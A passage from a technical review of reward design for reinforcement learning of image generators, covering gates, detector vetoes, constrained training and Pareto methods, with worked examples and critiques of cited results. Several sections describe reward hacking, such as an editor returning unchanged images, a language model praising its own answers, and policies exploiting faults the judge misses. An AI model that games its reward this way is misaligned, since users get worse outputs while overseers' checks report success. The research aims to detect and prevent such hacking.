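With GDPO, the conditional reward raised accuracy by 4.6 points, to above the untrained level, but the share of over-length answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. The conditional reward also made the effect of the weights more predictable. Lowering the weight of the ordinary length reward had not reliably shifted the policy toward correctness, but with the conditional reward, lowering the weight from 1.0 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of long answers.

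The 4.6-point accuracy gain is uncertain because this AIME test has only 30 problems, so the gain amounts to about one and a half problems. On four other mathematics benchmarks, the conditional reward with GDPO changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +1.9 points. The same reward with the raw sum lowered accuracy on three of the four and left the other unchanged. The threshold seems to need separate normalisation to work well, at least on these tasks.

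The October recipe doesn't use the obvious gate for images, which would count the preference reward only when the faithfulness score reaches some threshold. With that gate, a beautiful picture of three giraffes would earn no preference reward if the user had asked for four.

Applying the formula directly to preference scores would cause a problem, because their zero point is arbitrary. Suppose three images pass the threshold with preference scores of −1, −2 and −3, and a fourth fails and gets 0. The failed image then has the highest preference reward in the group. Normalising first doesn't solve this, because the average becomes 0 and any below-average image that passes gets a lower reward than one that fails. Liu and colleagues avoid the problem because their length reward can't go below 0. Gating a preference score would require either transforming the scores to make them positive first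 or giving failed images a reward no higher than the worst score in the group.

### Gated rewards for images

Multiplying rewards gives a softer gate with no threshold. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Your Critic*, used this to train an image editor, Qwen-Image-Edit. One reward, execution, measured whether the editor had carried out the instruction. The other, consistency, measured whether it had left everything else alone. With a plain sum, the policy learned to return the original image almost unchanged, which is perfectly consistent. The replacement was

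R = execution · (0.6 + 0.4 · consistency)

Suppose execution and consistency are each scored from 0 to 1. An unchanged image scores 0 for execution and 1 for consistency, while a clumsy early edit scores 0.4 and 0.5. An equal-weight sum gives 0.50 to the unchanged image and 0.45 to the edit, so training discourages the attempt. Multiplying the scores gives 0 and 0.20, so the edit earns the higher reward. With the product, consistency adds nothing to the reward until the policy edits something, and it counts for more as execution improves.

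| Reward | Score on GEdit-Bench |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.54 |
| 0.5 · execution + 0.5 · consistency | 1.06 |
| 0.6 · execution + 0.4 · consistency | 6.51 |
| Product form | 7.84 |

This is the clearest failure of a weighted sum in image training so far. It is also unusually easy to provoke, because an editing model can get a perfect consistency score by leaving the image unchanged. A text-to-image generator has no equally simple way to maximise a preference score. The large difference between the two sums suggests that a higher execution weight might have closed more of the gap.

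Zhao and colleagues use the same form for text-to-image generation, multiplying instruction following by (0.4 + 0.6 · quality). They introduced it after a policy trained only on instruction following began generating only black shadows of the requested objects for short prompts. They compared formulas only for editing, so the comparison doesn't show how much multiplying helps in text-to-image generation.

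*Compositional Reward Models for Conditional Medical Image Generation* (Tyagi, Prathosh and Mausam, 2026) tests a chain of such gates on a generator that draws medical images from an outline of the tissue or lesion. The rewards, each between 0 and 1, are arranged in a fixed order. The training program multiplies each reward by the product of all earlier ones, or by 0.1 if that product is below 0.1. This minimum keeps some signal in the later rewards when an early one fails. GDPO then normalises each gated reward separately and adds the results.

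The comparison run also used GDPO, so this is a fairer test of gating than a comparison with a raw sum. The researchers evaluated the generated images by training other networks on them. A skin-lesion classifier reached 64.0% accuracy with gates and 59.8% with the ungated sum. A network that measures the ratio of two structures in gut biopsies had an average error of 39.6 with gates and 45.3 with the ungated sum.

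The order of the gates mattered a lot. Tyagi and colleagues tried all six orders of the three rewards. For cell images, only their chosen order beat the ungated sum, and the other five did worse than it. They acknowledge that choosing the order takes expert knowledge. Nobody has compared the two orders for a preference reward and a checklist, though putting faithfulness first seems natural.

*Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) also uses a hard threshold, but it keeps the image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, frozen and trains a small language model to rewrite prompts for it. An image earns a reward only if its CLIP similarity to the original prompt exceeds 0.2. Above that level, the reward is the similarity multiplied by e^Δ, where Δ is the gain in an aesthetic score over an image made from the original prompt. Both factors are positive, so an image that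 passes the threshold always earns more than one that fails.

There was no ungated run, so the experiment doesn't measure what the gate contributed. Average similarity was 0.27 without rewriting, 0.24 after ordinary GRPO training on this reward, and 0.26 when the policy was rewarded only for clearing the threshold. When Shekhawat and colleagues added a bonus for variety to the threshold-only reward, similarity fell to between 0.21 and 0.23, just above the threshold. A threshold doesn't reward the policy for exceeding the minimum, so any other reward can lower similarity toward the threshold.

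### The cost of a hard threshold

A higher threshold leaves less room for the rubric score to fall, but fewer images pass it. Suppose a prompt has 18 questions, each image has an 80% chance of passing each one independently, and the preference reward counts only for a perfect score. About 1.8% of images would qualify. In groups of 24 images, about 65% of groups would have no qualifying image and 28% would have exactly one. The preference model could compare faithful images in only the remaining 7%, so the policy would learn very little about beauty. Real answers are not independent, but weaker generators pass far fewer than 80% of the questions on hard prompts. For example, SD3.5-M passed about a third on Arena-T2I Hard.

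Normalisation causes a further problem when only one image in a group of 24 passes the gate. If that image has a positive preference reward and the rest have 0, normalising by the group's standard deviation gives it a score of 4.8 however good or bad it looks, so the preference reward acts as a second, very large reward for faithfulness.

A gate also makes the judge's mistakes matter more. With 18 questions and a threshold of 0.9, an image needs 17 correct details, so a single answer can switch the whole preference reward on or off. In an ordinary faithfulness score, the same answer changes the reward by 0.06. Even the better judges in the June test missed about one fault in six, often enough that some images will qualify by mistake. If the rewards are multiplied instead, as in Zhao and colleagues' method, one wrong answer changes the reward only slightly, but an image with a missing object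 also keeps most of its preference reward.

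## Vetoes against reward hacking

Choosing when a reward counts doesn't help if the reward favours a fault. For example, a preference model may give a high score to an attractive street scene with nonsense on the shop signs. To catch known faults of this kind, Ban and colleagues ask the judge model extra questions, called detectors. If a detector finds the fault, a veto cancels the image's preference reward.

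### Faults in the first trained model

Ban and colleagues first trained FLUX.2-dev without detectors, using the preference, faithfulness and gated constraint rewards. They then examined 205 failures of the best checkpoint and found two recurring faults. The first was garbled or unrequested text, such as meaningless strings on a napkin for a prompt that asked for no text. The second was a drift towards photorealism. When a prompt asked for the storybook style of the illustrator Elsa Beskow, the untrained model kept that style, but the trained model's image looked more like a cinematic photograph.

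The paper doesn't report how many of the 205 failures showed each fault, so it's unclear how much damage the two faults did. The audit may also overlap with the evaluation. On the 1,000 validation prompts, this model clearly lost 204 comparisons with the untrained one, one fewer than the number of failures in the audit. If these are the same cases, the team designed the detectors after seeing results on the evaluation prompts, which would favour the vetoed model in later comparisons on those prompts.

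Preference models are poor at detecting visible artifacts. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one that contained artifacts such as distorted objects. HPSv2 scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs, barely more than half. ImageReward, the best of the eight existing rewards they tested, had an accuracy of 0.68. They also trained Janus-Pro, an autoregressive generator, separately on HPSv2, an object detector, a model that checks the match to the prompt, and HPSv2 plus the object detector. All four runs produced artifacts, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

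### Two kinds of detector

Ban and colleagues wrote one detector for each fault. The questions are the same for every prompt, unlike those in the checklists.

| Detector | What the judge compares | Question, in short | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled text | Nothing; it sees only the new image | Is the image free of garbled, misspelled or needlessly repeated text? | Every prompt |
| Photorealism drift | The new image and the untrained model's image for the same prompt | Which image is more photorealistic, or are they the same? | Prompts that require a non-photographic style |

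The judge needs only one image to identify a misspelled word. Excessive realism in a storybook illustration is harder to define, so the judge compares the policy's image with the untrained model's, which at least shows which way the policy has moved. The judge makes this comparison twice, with the images in each order.

The comparison measures drift from the untrained model, though, and drift isn't always a fault. A slightly richer illustration could trigger the detector while still matching the requested style if the untrained model's version was very flat. Conversely, if the untrained model had already produced a photograph despite the request, an equally realistic image from the policy would pass.

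Before training, Gemini 3.1 Pro labels each prompt by whether each fault would conflict with the request. This applicability gate works like the intent gate on the constraint reward. It stops the photorealism detector from penalising a realistic image when the user asked for a photograph. The text detector applies to every prompt, so the gate affects only the photorealism detector.

### The veto formula

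Let z be an image's normalised preference score. Let v be 1 if at least one applicable detector fires and 0 otherwise. The new preference score is

z − v·max(z, 0)

If one or more detectors fire, a score of 1.6 becomes 0 and a score of −0.8 stays at −0.8. Otherwise, the score doesn't change. The detectors never affect the faithfulness and constraint rewards.

Ban and colleagues argue that the veto is safer than treating the detector as another reward, which would give 1 for a clean image and 0 for a faulty one, then be normalised and added to the others. With a veto, in their view, avoiding a fault earns no extra reward, so the policy has no new target to exploit.

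We can test this argument on the earlier example of four images. Suppose image 1, which had the best preference score and the worst faithfulness, contains garbled text, and the other three are clean. The table treats the four images as the whole batch and omits the final division by the standard deviation.

| Image | No detector | Added reward | Veto, before centring | Veto, after centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
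| 1 (garbled) | 0.42 | −1.31 | −1.21 | −0.80 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 1.30 | 0.73 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 4 | −1.54 | −0.97 | −1.54 | −1.14 |

Both methods make image 1 less likely instead of more likely. The veto leaves the rewards of the three clean images unchanged, as claimed. But the update uses advantages, which are calculated by subtracting the group's mean reward. The veto lowers that mean by 0.41, so the advantage of each clean image rises by 0.41, even for image 4, which is poor on both rewards. The added reward raises each of these advantages by 0.58. This objection is not in the October paper; it comes from applying the paper's formulas to the example.

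In general, each clean image gains the cancelled score divided by the size of the group. With one garbled image in a group of 24 and the same cancelled score of 1.63, each clean image gains only 0.07. The gain is smaller in larger groups but never disappears, because a method that compares images within a group can't penalise one without favouring the rest.

The policy also still benefits when the judge misses a flaw. If the judge overlooks the garbled text in image 1, its advantage is 0.42 instead of −0.80. Training could therefore favour text that is too small or blurred for the judge to notice, as well as images without garbled text. The veto creates this incentive only for images with above-average preference scores, whereas an added reward creates it for every image.

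### Faults that escape the veto

The veto has no effect on an image whose preference score is zero or below. If the garbled text were in image 3 instead, its preference score would stay at −0.82 and its total at 0.40. Training would make this garbled image more likely because of its excellent faithfulness. Image 2, with a preference score of exactly 0, would still rank first. An exploit can also raise a preference score without lifting it above zero. If the garbled text had raised image 3's score from −1.5 to −0.82, the image would keep the whole gain.

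That cut-off is the average of the whole batch, so the veto affects subjects unequally if the preference model scores some higher than others. Suppose four logos have normalised preference scores of −1.2, −0.9, −0.8 and −0.3, and the last has garbled text. The veto doesn't change its score, which is already below 0, so it remains the best in its group. If four castles score 1.0, 1.3, 1.4 and 1.9, and the last again has garbled text, the veto cuts its score to 0, one point below the lowest of the other three. Centring the scores within each group before applying the veto would remove this difference, but the paper's ablations don't include that version.

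If every image in a group has the fault, the group contains no fault-free image for the policy to move towards. The veto then only cancels the positive preference scores, and the other rewards determine the ranking.

A veto also can't act on a fault that has no detector, and the faults vary with the reward and the training method. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* reports that preference rewards often produce recurring styles, colours and visual templates, while automatic checks of content tend to produce simplified or missing backgrounds. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) reports unrequested people and a drift towards animation late in training. A detector for photorealism would miss this drift because the images become less photorealistic.

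Auditing one checkpoint may not be enough. In *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026), long training with Flow-GRPO led to grid-like noise and sudden changes of style for almost all prompts. Some of the artifacts at epoch 830 had disappeared by epoch 835, and images from epochs 670 and 1000 tended towards a simple cartoon style. A team that inspected only epoch 835 would have had no reason to write a detector for the noise.

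Ban and colleagues audited again when they changed generators. They saw no clear reward hacking after training Ideogram-4, so they used no detectors with that model.

### Added reward against veto

The October ablation compares the two ways of using the detectors on FLUX.2-dev. The table also includes the model trained without detectors. All figures are win rates against the untrained generator.

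| Judge | Preference reward | No detectors | Added reward | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Arena reward model | 0.642 | 0.526 | 0.635 |
| Gemini | PickScore | 0.581 | 0.419 | 0.571 |
| GPT-5.4 | Arena reward model | 0.562 | 0.473 | 0.567 |
| GPT-5.4 | PickScore | 0.611 | 0.411 | 0.585 |

The veto beat the added reward by 9 to 17 points, far more than sampling error over the prompts. On the 791 public MMRB2 prompts, the gap was about 10 points (0.563 against 0.467). Each version had only one training run, but the veto did better with both preference rewards and both judges. Adding the detectors as a reward was also much worse than leaving them out, and with PickScore it made the generator clearly worse than before training.

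This is strong evidence against that particular added reward, but it doesn't establish the reason. Ban and colleagues blame the new target that an added reward creates. The added reward was also much stronger than the veto. If a fraction p of the images in a batch have a fault, normalising a score of 0 or 1 places clean and faulty images

1 / √(p(1 − p))

apart. This gap is never less than 2, its value when half of the images are faulty, and it reaches 4.6 when only 5% are. A vetoed image loses 4.6 only if its preference score was 4.6 standard deviations above the batch average, which almost never happens. With the added reward, a rare fault, or a rare mistake by the judge, can outweigh preference and faithfulness together.

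Ban and colleagues gave the added reward a weight of 1. They don't report a run with a smaller weight, or one that subtracts a modest fixed penalty when a detector fires. Such a penalty would apply to faulty images with low preference scores, which the veto misses, and it wouldn't grow as faults become rare.

Adding a detector reward can work. Hong and colleagues built a detector from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and automatically tuned its instructions on about 200 labelled images. It scored the clean image higher in 161 of 202 test pairs. They added it to each of their training rewards for Janus-Pro-1B and tested the resulting models on WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o scores the images.

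| Training reward | Consistency with the prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| HPSv2 + artifact detector | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.547 |
| HPSv2 + object detector | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.596 |
| HPSv2 + object detector + artifact detector | 0.334 | 0.577 | 0.521 |

Realism improved by about 0.1 in both cases, while aesthetics got somewhat worse and consistency didn't fall. The score may have worked better as a reward because it is the judge's probability that the image is clean, so an image with fewer faults can get a slightly higher reward than one with many. Artifacts were also common in this generator's output. The experiment didn't include a vetoed run on Janus-Pro, though, so it can't show which method is better there.

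### What the veto changed overall

FLUX.2-dev trained with vetoes didn't beat the version trained without detectors. Its win rate was lower in three of the four comparisons and higher in the other, and on the public prompts both models scored 0.563. The differences in win rate are small, except perhaps the 2.6 points with PickScore under GPT-5.4, and even there the 95% intervals overlap.

The veto did change why the judge preferred the model's images. Clean text accounted for 9% of its wins, up from 3% without the veto, and faithfulness for 16%, up from 9%. This suggests that the text detector worked as intended. On the 1,000 validation prompts, clear losses rose from 204 to 234, but the reported win rates imply that clear wins also rose, from about 487 to 503. The veto therefore seems to have fixed some failures and introduced others, which Ban and colleagues later use to their advantage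 by merging the two models.

There is less evidence about photorealism. The paper doesn't report how often either detector fired, or whether style drift became rarer.

The applicability gate had a clearer benefit, at least with the Arena reward model. Under the Gemini judge, the win rate was 0.559 when both detectors applied to every prompt and 0.635 with the gate. Under GPT-5.4, the rates were 0.500 and 0.567. The paper's discussion attributes gains of 10.9 and 9.4 points to the gate, but those are the gains of the veto over the added reward. The gate alone added 7.6 and 6.7 points. With PickScore, the gate made almost no difference under Gemini (0.570 and 0.571) and added 3.3 points under GPT-5.4.

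Without the gate, when a prompt asks for a photograph, the policy's image can trigger a veto by looking more realistic than the untrained model's. The policy then loses the preference reward for some of its best photographs. PickScore may encourage photorealism less than the Arena reward model does, which would make these mistaken vetoes rarer, but the paper has no measurements to confirm this.

### Veto rules for language models

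Researchers who train language models on rubrics used vetoes earlier and have tested them more directly. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, followed much the same procedure as the October paper. They looked through early training runs for answers with suspiciously high rewards, sorted the exploits into types, and wrote a new rubric to catch them in later runs. The published version of this rubric gives a score of zero to any answer that contains praise of the user's question or of the answer itself, such as a note calling the response well structured, however good the rest is. They report that the rubric prevented sudden jumps in reward and allowed longer training, but give no controlled comparison.

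A veto in this literature often cancels the whole reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an answer about an image a score of zero if it fails one essential criterion, only partly meets two, or contains a fault such as a repetition loop. *V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists typical hallucinations for each question, and a confirmed one cancels the credit for both the final answer and the rubric.

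With normalised image rewards, cancelling the whole total would cause the same problem as a gate does when scores are negative. If image 4 had the garbled text, cancelling would raise its total from −1.54 to 0. The October formula avoids this by cancelling only positive preference scores.

*CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares a full veto with averaging. During training, a judge model compares the highest-scoring answer for each prompt with a good reference answer from GPT-4.1. If the policy has exploited a criterion, the judge either rewrites that criterion or adds one that forbids the exploit. In one case, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast and the policy returned Python code, because the rubric required only "a script". The reward is the share of criteria met, or zero if the answer violates any anti-exploit criterion. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Base on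 three benchmarks of instruction following and general quality.

| Training reward | Arena-Hard | InfoBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric | 2.0 | 81.2 | 2.65 |
| Anti-exploit criteria, averaged with the rest | 3.4 | 80.8 | 2.80 |
| Anti-exploit criteria as a veto | 5.3 | 82.9 | 2.91 |
| The same veto, without reference answers | 4.4 | 77.4 | 2.57 |

The veto did better than averaging on all three benchmarks. Averaging still did better than the fixed rubric on two of them, so the added criteria did far less harm here than in the image experiments. One likely reason is that each new criterion was only one item in a longer list, whereas the image detectors formed a separate reward with the same weight as the whole faithfulness checklist.

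*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes a similar failure in medical rubrics to the weighted sum, which lets points on one criterion offset points on another at a fixed rate. It instead groups the criteria into a few dimensions, each with a failure clause that cancels the credit for that dimension only. Adding a needless high-risk medical test to answers to 300 clinical cases raised the ordinary rubric reward by 0.3 and lowered the new reward by 5.8. On physicians' criteria kept out of training, Qwen3-4B scored 54.1 before training, 26.0 after training with the ordinary reward, and 36.8 after training with the new one. Grouping the original criteria without failure clauses recovered about a third of the loss seen with the ordinary reward, so the clauses may have contributed little to the final result.

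*AdvancedIF* (2025) rewards Llama 4 Maverick only when an answer meets every criterion, including some meant to prevent reward hacking. With this rule, the model averaged 58.1 over three kinds of instruction following, compared with 53.6 for partial credit, but it scored lower on one of the three (56.4 compared with 64.4).

Like a gate, a veto makes the judge's mistakes matter more, which explains the last row of the table from Li and colleagues. Human checkers agreed with 99.1% of the judge's decisions about exploits when it had a reference answer, but with only 67.1% when it didn't. With so many wrong decisions, the vetoed model scored below the fixed-rubric model on InfoBench and FollowBench. This supports comparing an image with a reference, as the photorealism detector does, although its reference is an untrained model's image, a much weaker standard than a carefully checked answer.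 Ban and colleagues report no accuracy figures for either of their detectors.

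## Constraints and Pareto methods

Gates and vetoes determine when a reward applies, but the designer still has to choose its weight. With a constraint, the designer instead sets a minimum level, such as an average faithfulness of 0.8, and training adjusts the weight to reach it. Pareto methods compare images on each reward separately, with the aim of avoiding weights altogether.

### A weight that adjusts itself

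Suppose the designer wants the highest average preference score that still keeps average faithfulness at or above a floor b. Lagrange's method combines the goal and the constraint in one formula, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = E[r_pref] + λ·(E[r_faith] − b) − β·KL(π‖π₀)

Here E is an average over the images that the policy π generates, and the last term is the usual drift penalty. The multiplier λ is a number that can't go below zero. Updates to the policy increase L, and updates to the multiplier decrease it. One round has three steps:

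1. Generate a batch of images and score them with both rewards.
2. Give each image the reward r_pref + λ·r_faith, compute the advantages and update the policy as usual. The term −λb is the same for every image, so it cancels when the group's mean is subtracted.
3. Replace λ with max(0, λ + η·(b − f)), where f is the batch's average faithfulness and η is a step size.

Suppose the faithfulness floor is 0.80, the step size is 5 and the multiplier λ is currently 2. One image scores 1.0 for preference and 0.60 for faithfulness, and another scores 0.4 and 0.88. Their rewards, preference plus λ times faithfulness, are 2.20 and 2.16, so training slightly favours the first image. If the batch's average faithfulness is 0.74, λ rises by 5 × 0.06 to 2.3. The two images would then earn 2.38 and 2.42, so training would favour the second. If average faithfulness later reaches 0.84, λ drops to 2.1 and the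 first image again earns the higher reward.

The multiplier λ is therefore a reward weight that rises when faithfulness is below the floor and falls when it is above. If faithfulness stays above the floor even without its own reward, λ reaches zero and the policy trains on preference alone. If easy preference gains pull faithfulness below the floor halfway through a run, λ rises, whereas a hand-set weight would stay the same.

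Constrained training of this kind came to language models from control and robotics. In 2023, Moskovitz and colleagues trained a language model on several reward models, using Lagrange multipliers to weight the rewards. The constraints were meant to keep each score from rising past the point where further gains made the text worse. A similar limit might also help when a preference model's score keeps rising while the images get worse.

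### A floor on the average

With constraints, the reward within one update is still a weighted sum. Khalafi, Hounie and colleagues (2025), in *Composition and Alignment of Diffusion Models using Constrained Learning*, prove that for floors on any number of rewards, the best constrained policy is also the ideal policy for some set of fixed weights. The proof assumes that some policy exceeds every floor and that the network can represent any distribution. Under these assumptions, constraints can't reach any policy that fixed weights couldn't. Their advantage is that training finds the weights within one run, and a floor is easier to interpret than a weight.

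A floor on average faithfulness also does little to favor the balanced image C from the earlier example. With (preference, faithfulness) scores of A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.45, 0.45), a faithfulness floor of 0.4 and no drift penalty, the best policy makes A 60% of the time and B 40%. Its average preference is 0.6, compared with 0.45 for C, but 60% of users get an image with a faithfulness score of 0.

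The designer can fix this by having the constraint set a minimum share of acceptable images. The extra reward is then 1 for each image with a faithfulness of at least 0.4 and 0 for the rest. If the minimum is 90%, the best policy makes C 90% of the time and A 10% of the time. The algorithm stays the same, but this extra reward has the drawbacks of a threshold gate, because small improvements below the threshold earn nothing.

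The average also covers all prompts, so a policy that scores 0.95 on easy prompts and 0.65 on hard ones meets a floor of 0.80 if the two kinds are equally common. Separate floors for different kinds of prompt would prevent high scores on easy prompts from offsetting low scores on hard ones, but each floor would need its own multiplier.

### Constrained training of Stable Diffusion

Khalafi and colleagues tested their method on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a LoRA adapter. Unlike the goal above, theirs is to find the policy closest to the original model among those that meet a minimum for every reward. Exceeding a minimum brings no further benefit, so there is less incentive to keep raising a preference score. They train the generator by passing gradients back through the reward models, so the rewards must be differentiable.

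Their first experiment used MPS, a preference model, as the main reward. Training on MPS alone gave oversaturated images with harsh contrast, so they added two rewards that penalised saturation and local contrast. They rescaled all three rewards using averages and standard deviations from several batches, then compared equal weights with a floor of 50% improvement on each. With equal weights, the MPS score fell because the policy traded it for gains on the other two rewards. With floors, the policy came close to meeting all three.

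A second experiment used five scores: an aesthetic predictor, HPS, PickScore, ImageReward and MPS. Training with equal weights raised some scores a lot but did little for HPS. The constrained run raised every score to its floor and drifted less from the original model.

Both experiments compare floors only with equal weights. By Khalafi and colleagues' own theorem, some other fixed weights should do about as well, so the results show that constraints can save a search for weights. They don't show that a well-chosen weighted sum would have failed. The evaluation also relies on the training rewards and example images, without human votes. (Anyone implementing the method should note that the published multiplier update has the wrong sign. As printed, it would lower a reward's weight when that reward is below its floor.)

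Related work constrains diffusion models in other ways. *Constrained Diffusion Models via Dual Training*, an earlier paper, constrained the output distribution to counter biases in the training data. *Constrained Diffusion Models with Primal-Dual Inference* (2026) trains a single network for a range of multipliers and adjusts the multipliers while denoising an image, instead of in a separate training loop.

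### Unreachable floors and unreliable judges

The theory assumes that some policy can exceed every floor. If none can, the multiplier λ keeps growing. Suppose the floor is 0.9 but the generator can't get above 0.8. With a step size of 5, λ rises by at least 0.5 per update and passes 75 by the end of a 150-update run. At that weight, failing one question out of 18 lowers the reward by the equivalent of more than 4 preference points, so the policy is effectively training on faithfulness alone. Training that way made FLUX.2-dev worse in the October experiments.

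A cap on λ limits the damage. A safer floor is the model's faithfulness before reinforcement learning, which the starting policy already meets. For example, when training on HPSv3 made SD3.5-M less faithful, such a floor would have raised the weight on faithfulness as soon as the decline began.

The floor also applies to the judged score, which can differ from true faithfulness. If the judge accepts every correct detail and one in six wrong ones, a judged score of 0.90 corresponds to a true score of 0.88. If it accepts half of the wrong details, the true score is 0.80. These figures assume the judge misses faults at random. In training, the policy can meet the floor by making the kinds of faults the judge tends to miss, so true faithfulness can keep falling while λ stays low.

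A judge that wrongly rejects correct details can make a floor unreachable. If it rejects 5% of them, even perfect images average 0.95, so with a floor of 0.97 the multiplier grows without bound.

### Choosing images without weights

One image dominates another if it is at least as good on every reward and better on at least one. Non-dominated selection keeps the images that no other image in the group dominates. The table shows this selection for six images for one prompt.

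| Image | Preference | Faithfulness | Images that dominate it | Images it dominates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | none | 6 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | none | 4, 5, 6 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 1.0 | none | 5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 2 | 5, 6 |
| 5 | −1.0 | 0.6 | 2, 3, 4 | none |
| 6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1, 2, 4 | none |

Images 1, 2 and 3 form the group's Pareto front. Multiplying every preference score by 10 would leave the table's last two columns unchanged, so the selection needs neither weights nor normalisation. But it doesn't favour images with balanced scores. If one image has a higher preference score than all the others in the group, it is on the front even if it lacks half of the requested content, as image 1 does.

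Pareto selection also becomes less informative as rewards are added. If the rewards are independent, a group of 24 images contains on average about 4 non-dominated images with two rewards, 8 with three and 12 with four. Treating each checklist question as a separate reward would make this worse. With 18 independent questions, each with an 80% chance of being passed, plus a preference score, more than half of the images would be non-dominated.

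Parrot, published in 2024, brought this idea to reinforcement learning for image generators. According to Lyu and colleagues, it used Pareto-optimal selection to balance visual quality, the match to the prompt and human preference. It also trained a network that expands the user's prompt. Parrot predates Flow-GRPO, and its selection rule picked out only the best images.

*POCA* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also selects the worst images, which are those that dominate no other. In the table, these are images 5 and 6. Images in the best set provide the positive training signal, and those in the worst set provide the negative one. Image 4 is in neither set, so its advantage becomes zero. The algorithm still needs a combination rule because it computes one combined advantage for each remaining image.

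They trained AnyText, a generator specialised in rendering text, for 300 steps with 16 images per prompt. The rewards were HPS for preference, CLIP for the match to the prompt, and the accuracy of the rendered text. The full method also orders the prompts from easy to hard. The table shows results on English prompts.

| Method | Sentences rendered correctly | CLIP | HPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70.4% | 0.883 | 0.262 |
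| Equally weighted sum | 72.5% | 0.897 | 0.271 |
| Pareto selection | 73.8% | 0.900 | 0.270 |
| Pareto selection and prompt ordering | 76.5% | 0.899 | 0.269 |

Pareto selection alone raised text accuracy by 1.3 points, and prompt ordering added another 2.7. Both versions had slightly lower HPS scores than the sum. A sum with a larger weight on text might have given a similar tradeoff, but the main comparison includes only an equally weighted sum.

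### Pareto-guided optimal transport

Ba and colleagues use the Pareto front as a target. They argue that prompts differ in how high their scores can reasonably go, so one global target pushes some images past the point where a higher score still means a better picture. Their method takes a generator, a set of prompts and several differentiable reward models. It has an offline stage, which works as follows:

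1. Before training, generate 50 images for each prompt and keep the scores of the non-dominated ones as that prompt's front.
2. During training, generate new images and find those that the front dominates.
3. Match these images to points on the front at the lowest total cost, where the cost of a match is the squared distance between the two sets of scores. This matching problem is called optimal transport.
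4. Use the matching cost as the loss, and pass its gradient back through the reward models and the last two denoising steps.

For example, suppose two new images score (0.2, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.2), and the front has points at (0.6, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.6). Matching the first image to the first point and the second to the second gives a total squared distance of 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.64. The opposite matching gives 1.00. Training therefore moves each image towards the nearer point and largely preserves its balance of strengths.

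Every 100 steps, GPT-4o checks sample images for signs of reward hacking. If it finds any, the program drops the reward model responsible and returns to an earlier checkpoint. Training started with the reward models ICT, HP, CLIP and HPS. The program dropped HPS at step 200 and CLIP at step 600. At step 800 it switched to an online stage, in which each image's targets are the current images that dominate it.

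The matching cost depends on the scale of each reward, unlike non-dominated selection. In one set of measurements, ICT scores had a standard deviation of 0.09 and HP scores one of 0.0006, so a typical ICT difference would contribute over 20,000 times as much to the squared distance as a typical HP difference. The published formula does not rescale the scores, but HP improved so much that the code may do so.

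The table shows the share of prompts on which each trained version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo beat the original. "Separate targets" uses the same fronts but minimises each reward's distance from its own target, without optimal transport.

| Method | ICT | HP | Both | All four rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HP alone | 52.5% | 90.3% | 36.2% | 13.7% |
| Weighted sum, 4 : 4 : 1 : 1 | 52.0% | 57.2% | 29.5% | 12.4% |
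| Separate targets | 49.5% | 57.2% | 28.3% | 10.8% |
| Pareto-guided transport | 56.4% | 85.2% | 48.0% | 17.1% |

Ba and colleagues emphasise that their method beats training on HP alone by about 12 points in the share of prompts won on both ICT and HP. The figure for HP alone can't be right if the other columns are, because a model that wins on ICT for 52.5% of prompts and on HP for 90.3% must win on both for at least 42.7%. The true lead is therefore probably 5 points or less. The method's 48.0% is also what we would expect if its wins on ICT (56.4%) and HP (85.2%) were independent. The method improved both scores, but the improvements coincided in the same image no more often than they would by chance.

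Ba and colleagues didn't give the weighted sum a fair test. Every weighted sum they tried included HPS and CLIP, but their own method dropped those two rewards and ended with ICT and HP. They report no weighted sum of ICT and HP alone, which would show whether the gain came from optimal transport or from removing two troublesome rewards.

In a human study, people preferred the new method's images to the original's in 76.3% of comparisons, to a weighted sum's in 79.6%, and to the HP-only model's in 61.3%. All the published percentages correspond to whole numbers of wins out of 93, which suggests about 93 judgements per comparison. The margin of error on the 61.3% would then be about 10 points, so the advantage over HP alone is modest and uncertain.

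### Training on a vector of outcomes

Other methods change how a generator learns from pairs of images. Ordinary DPO favours everything about the winner of each pair, including its weaknesses. Jang and colleagues' multi-reward conditional DPO also gives the model information about which qualities were better in the winner. It takes human-labelled pairs from Pick-a-Pic and compares the two images in each pair using four scorers: an aesthetic predictor, CLIP, HPSv2 and PickScore. The human label and the four comparisons form a vector γ of five outcomes, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie.

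The generator receives γ as an extra input, encoded as words such as "win tie". For an image x, let

s(x, γ) = β·log( p(x | prompt, γ) / p₀(x | prompt) )

where p is the model under training and p₀ is the original. With x_w the image that people chose and x_l the other, the loss is

−log sigmoid( s(x_w, γ) − s(x_l, γ) ) − log sigmoid( s(x_l, −γ) − s(x_w, −γ) )

Suppose the chosen image is prettier but matches the prompt less well. The first term makes the chosen image more likely when the input specifies a win on aesthetics and a loss on prompt match. The second term makes the other image more likely when the input specifies the reverse. The model can thus learn from both images' strengths. To generate an image, the user specifies a win on every criterion, and the sampler steers away from what the model would generate for a loss.

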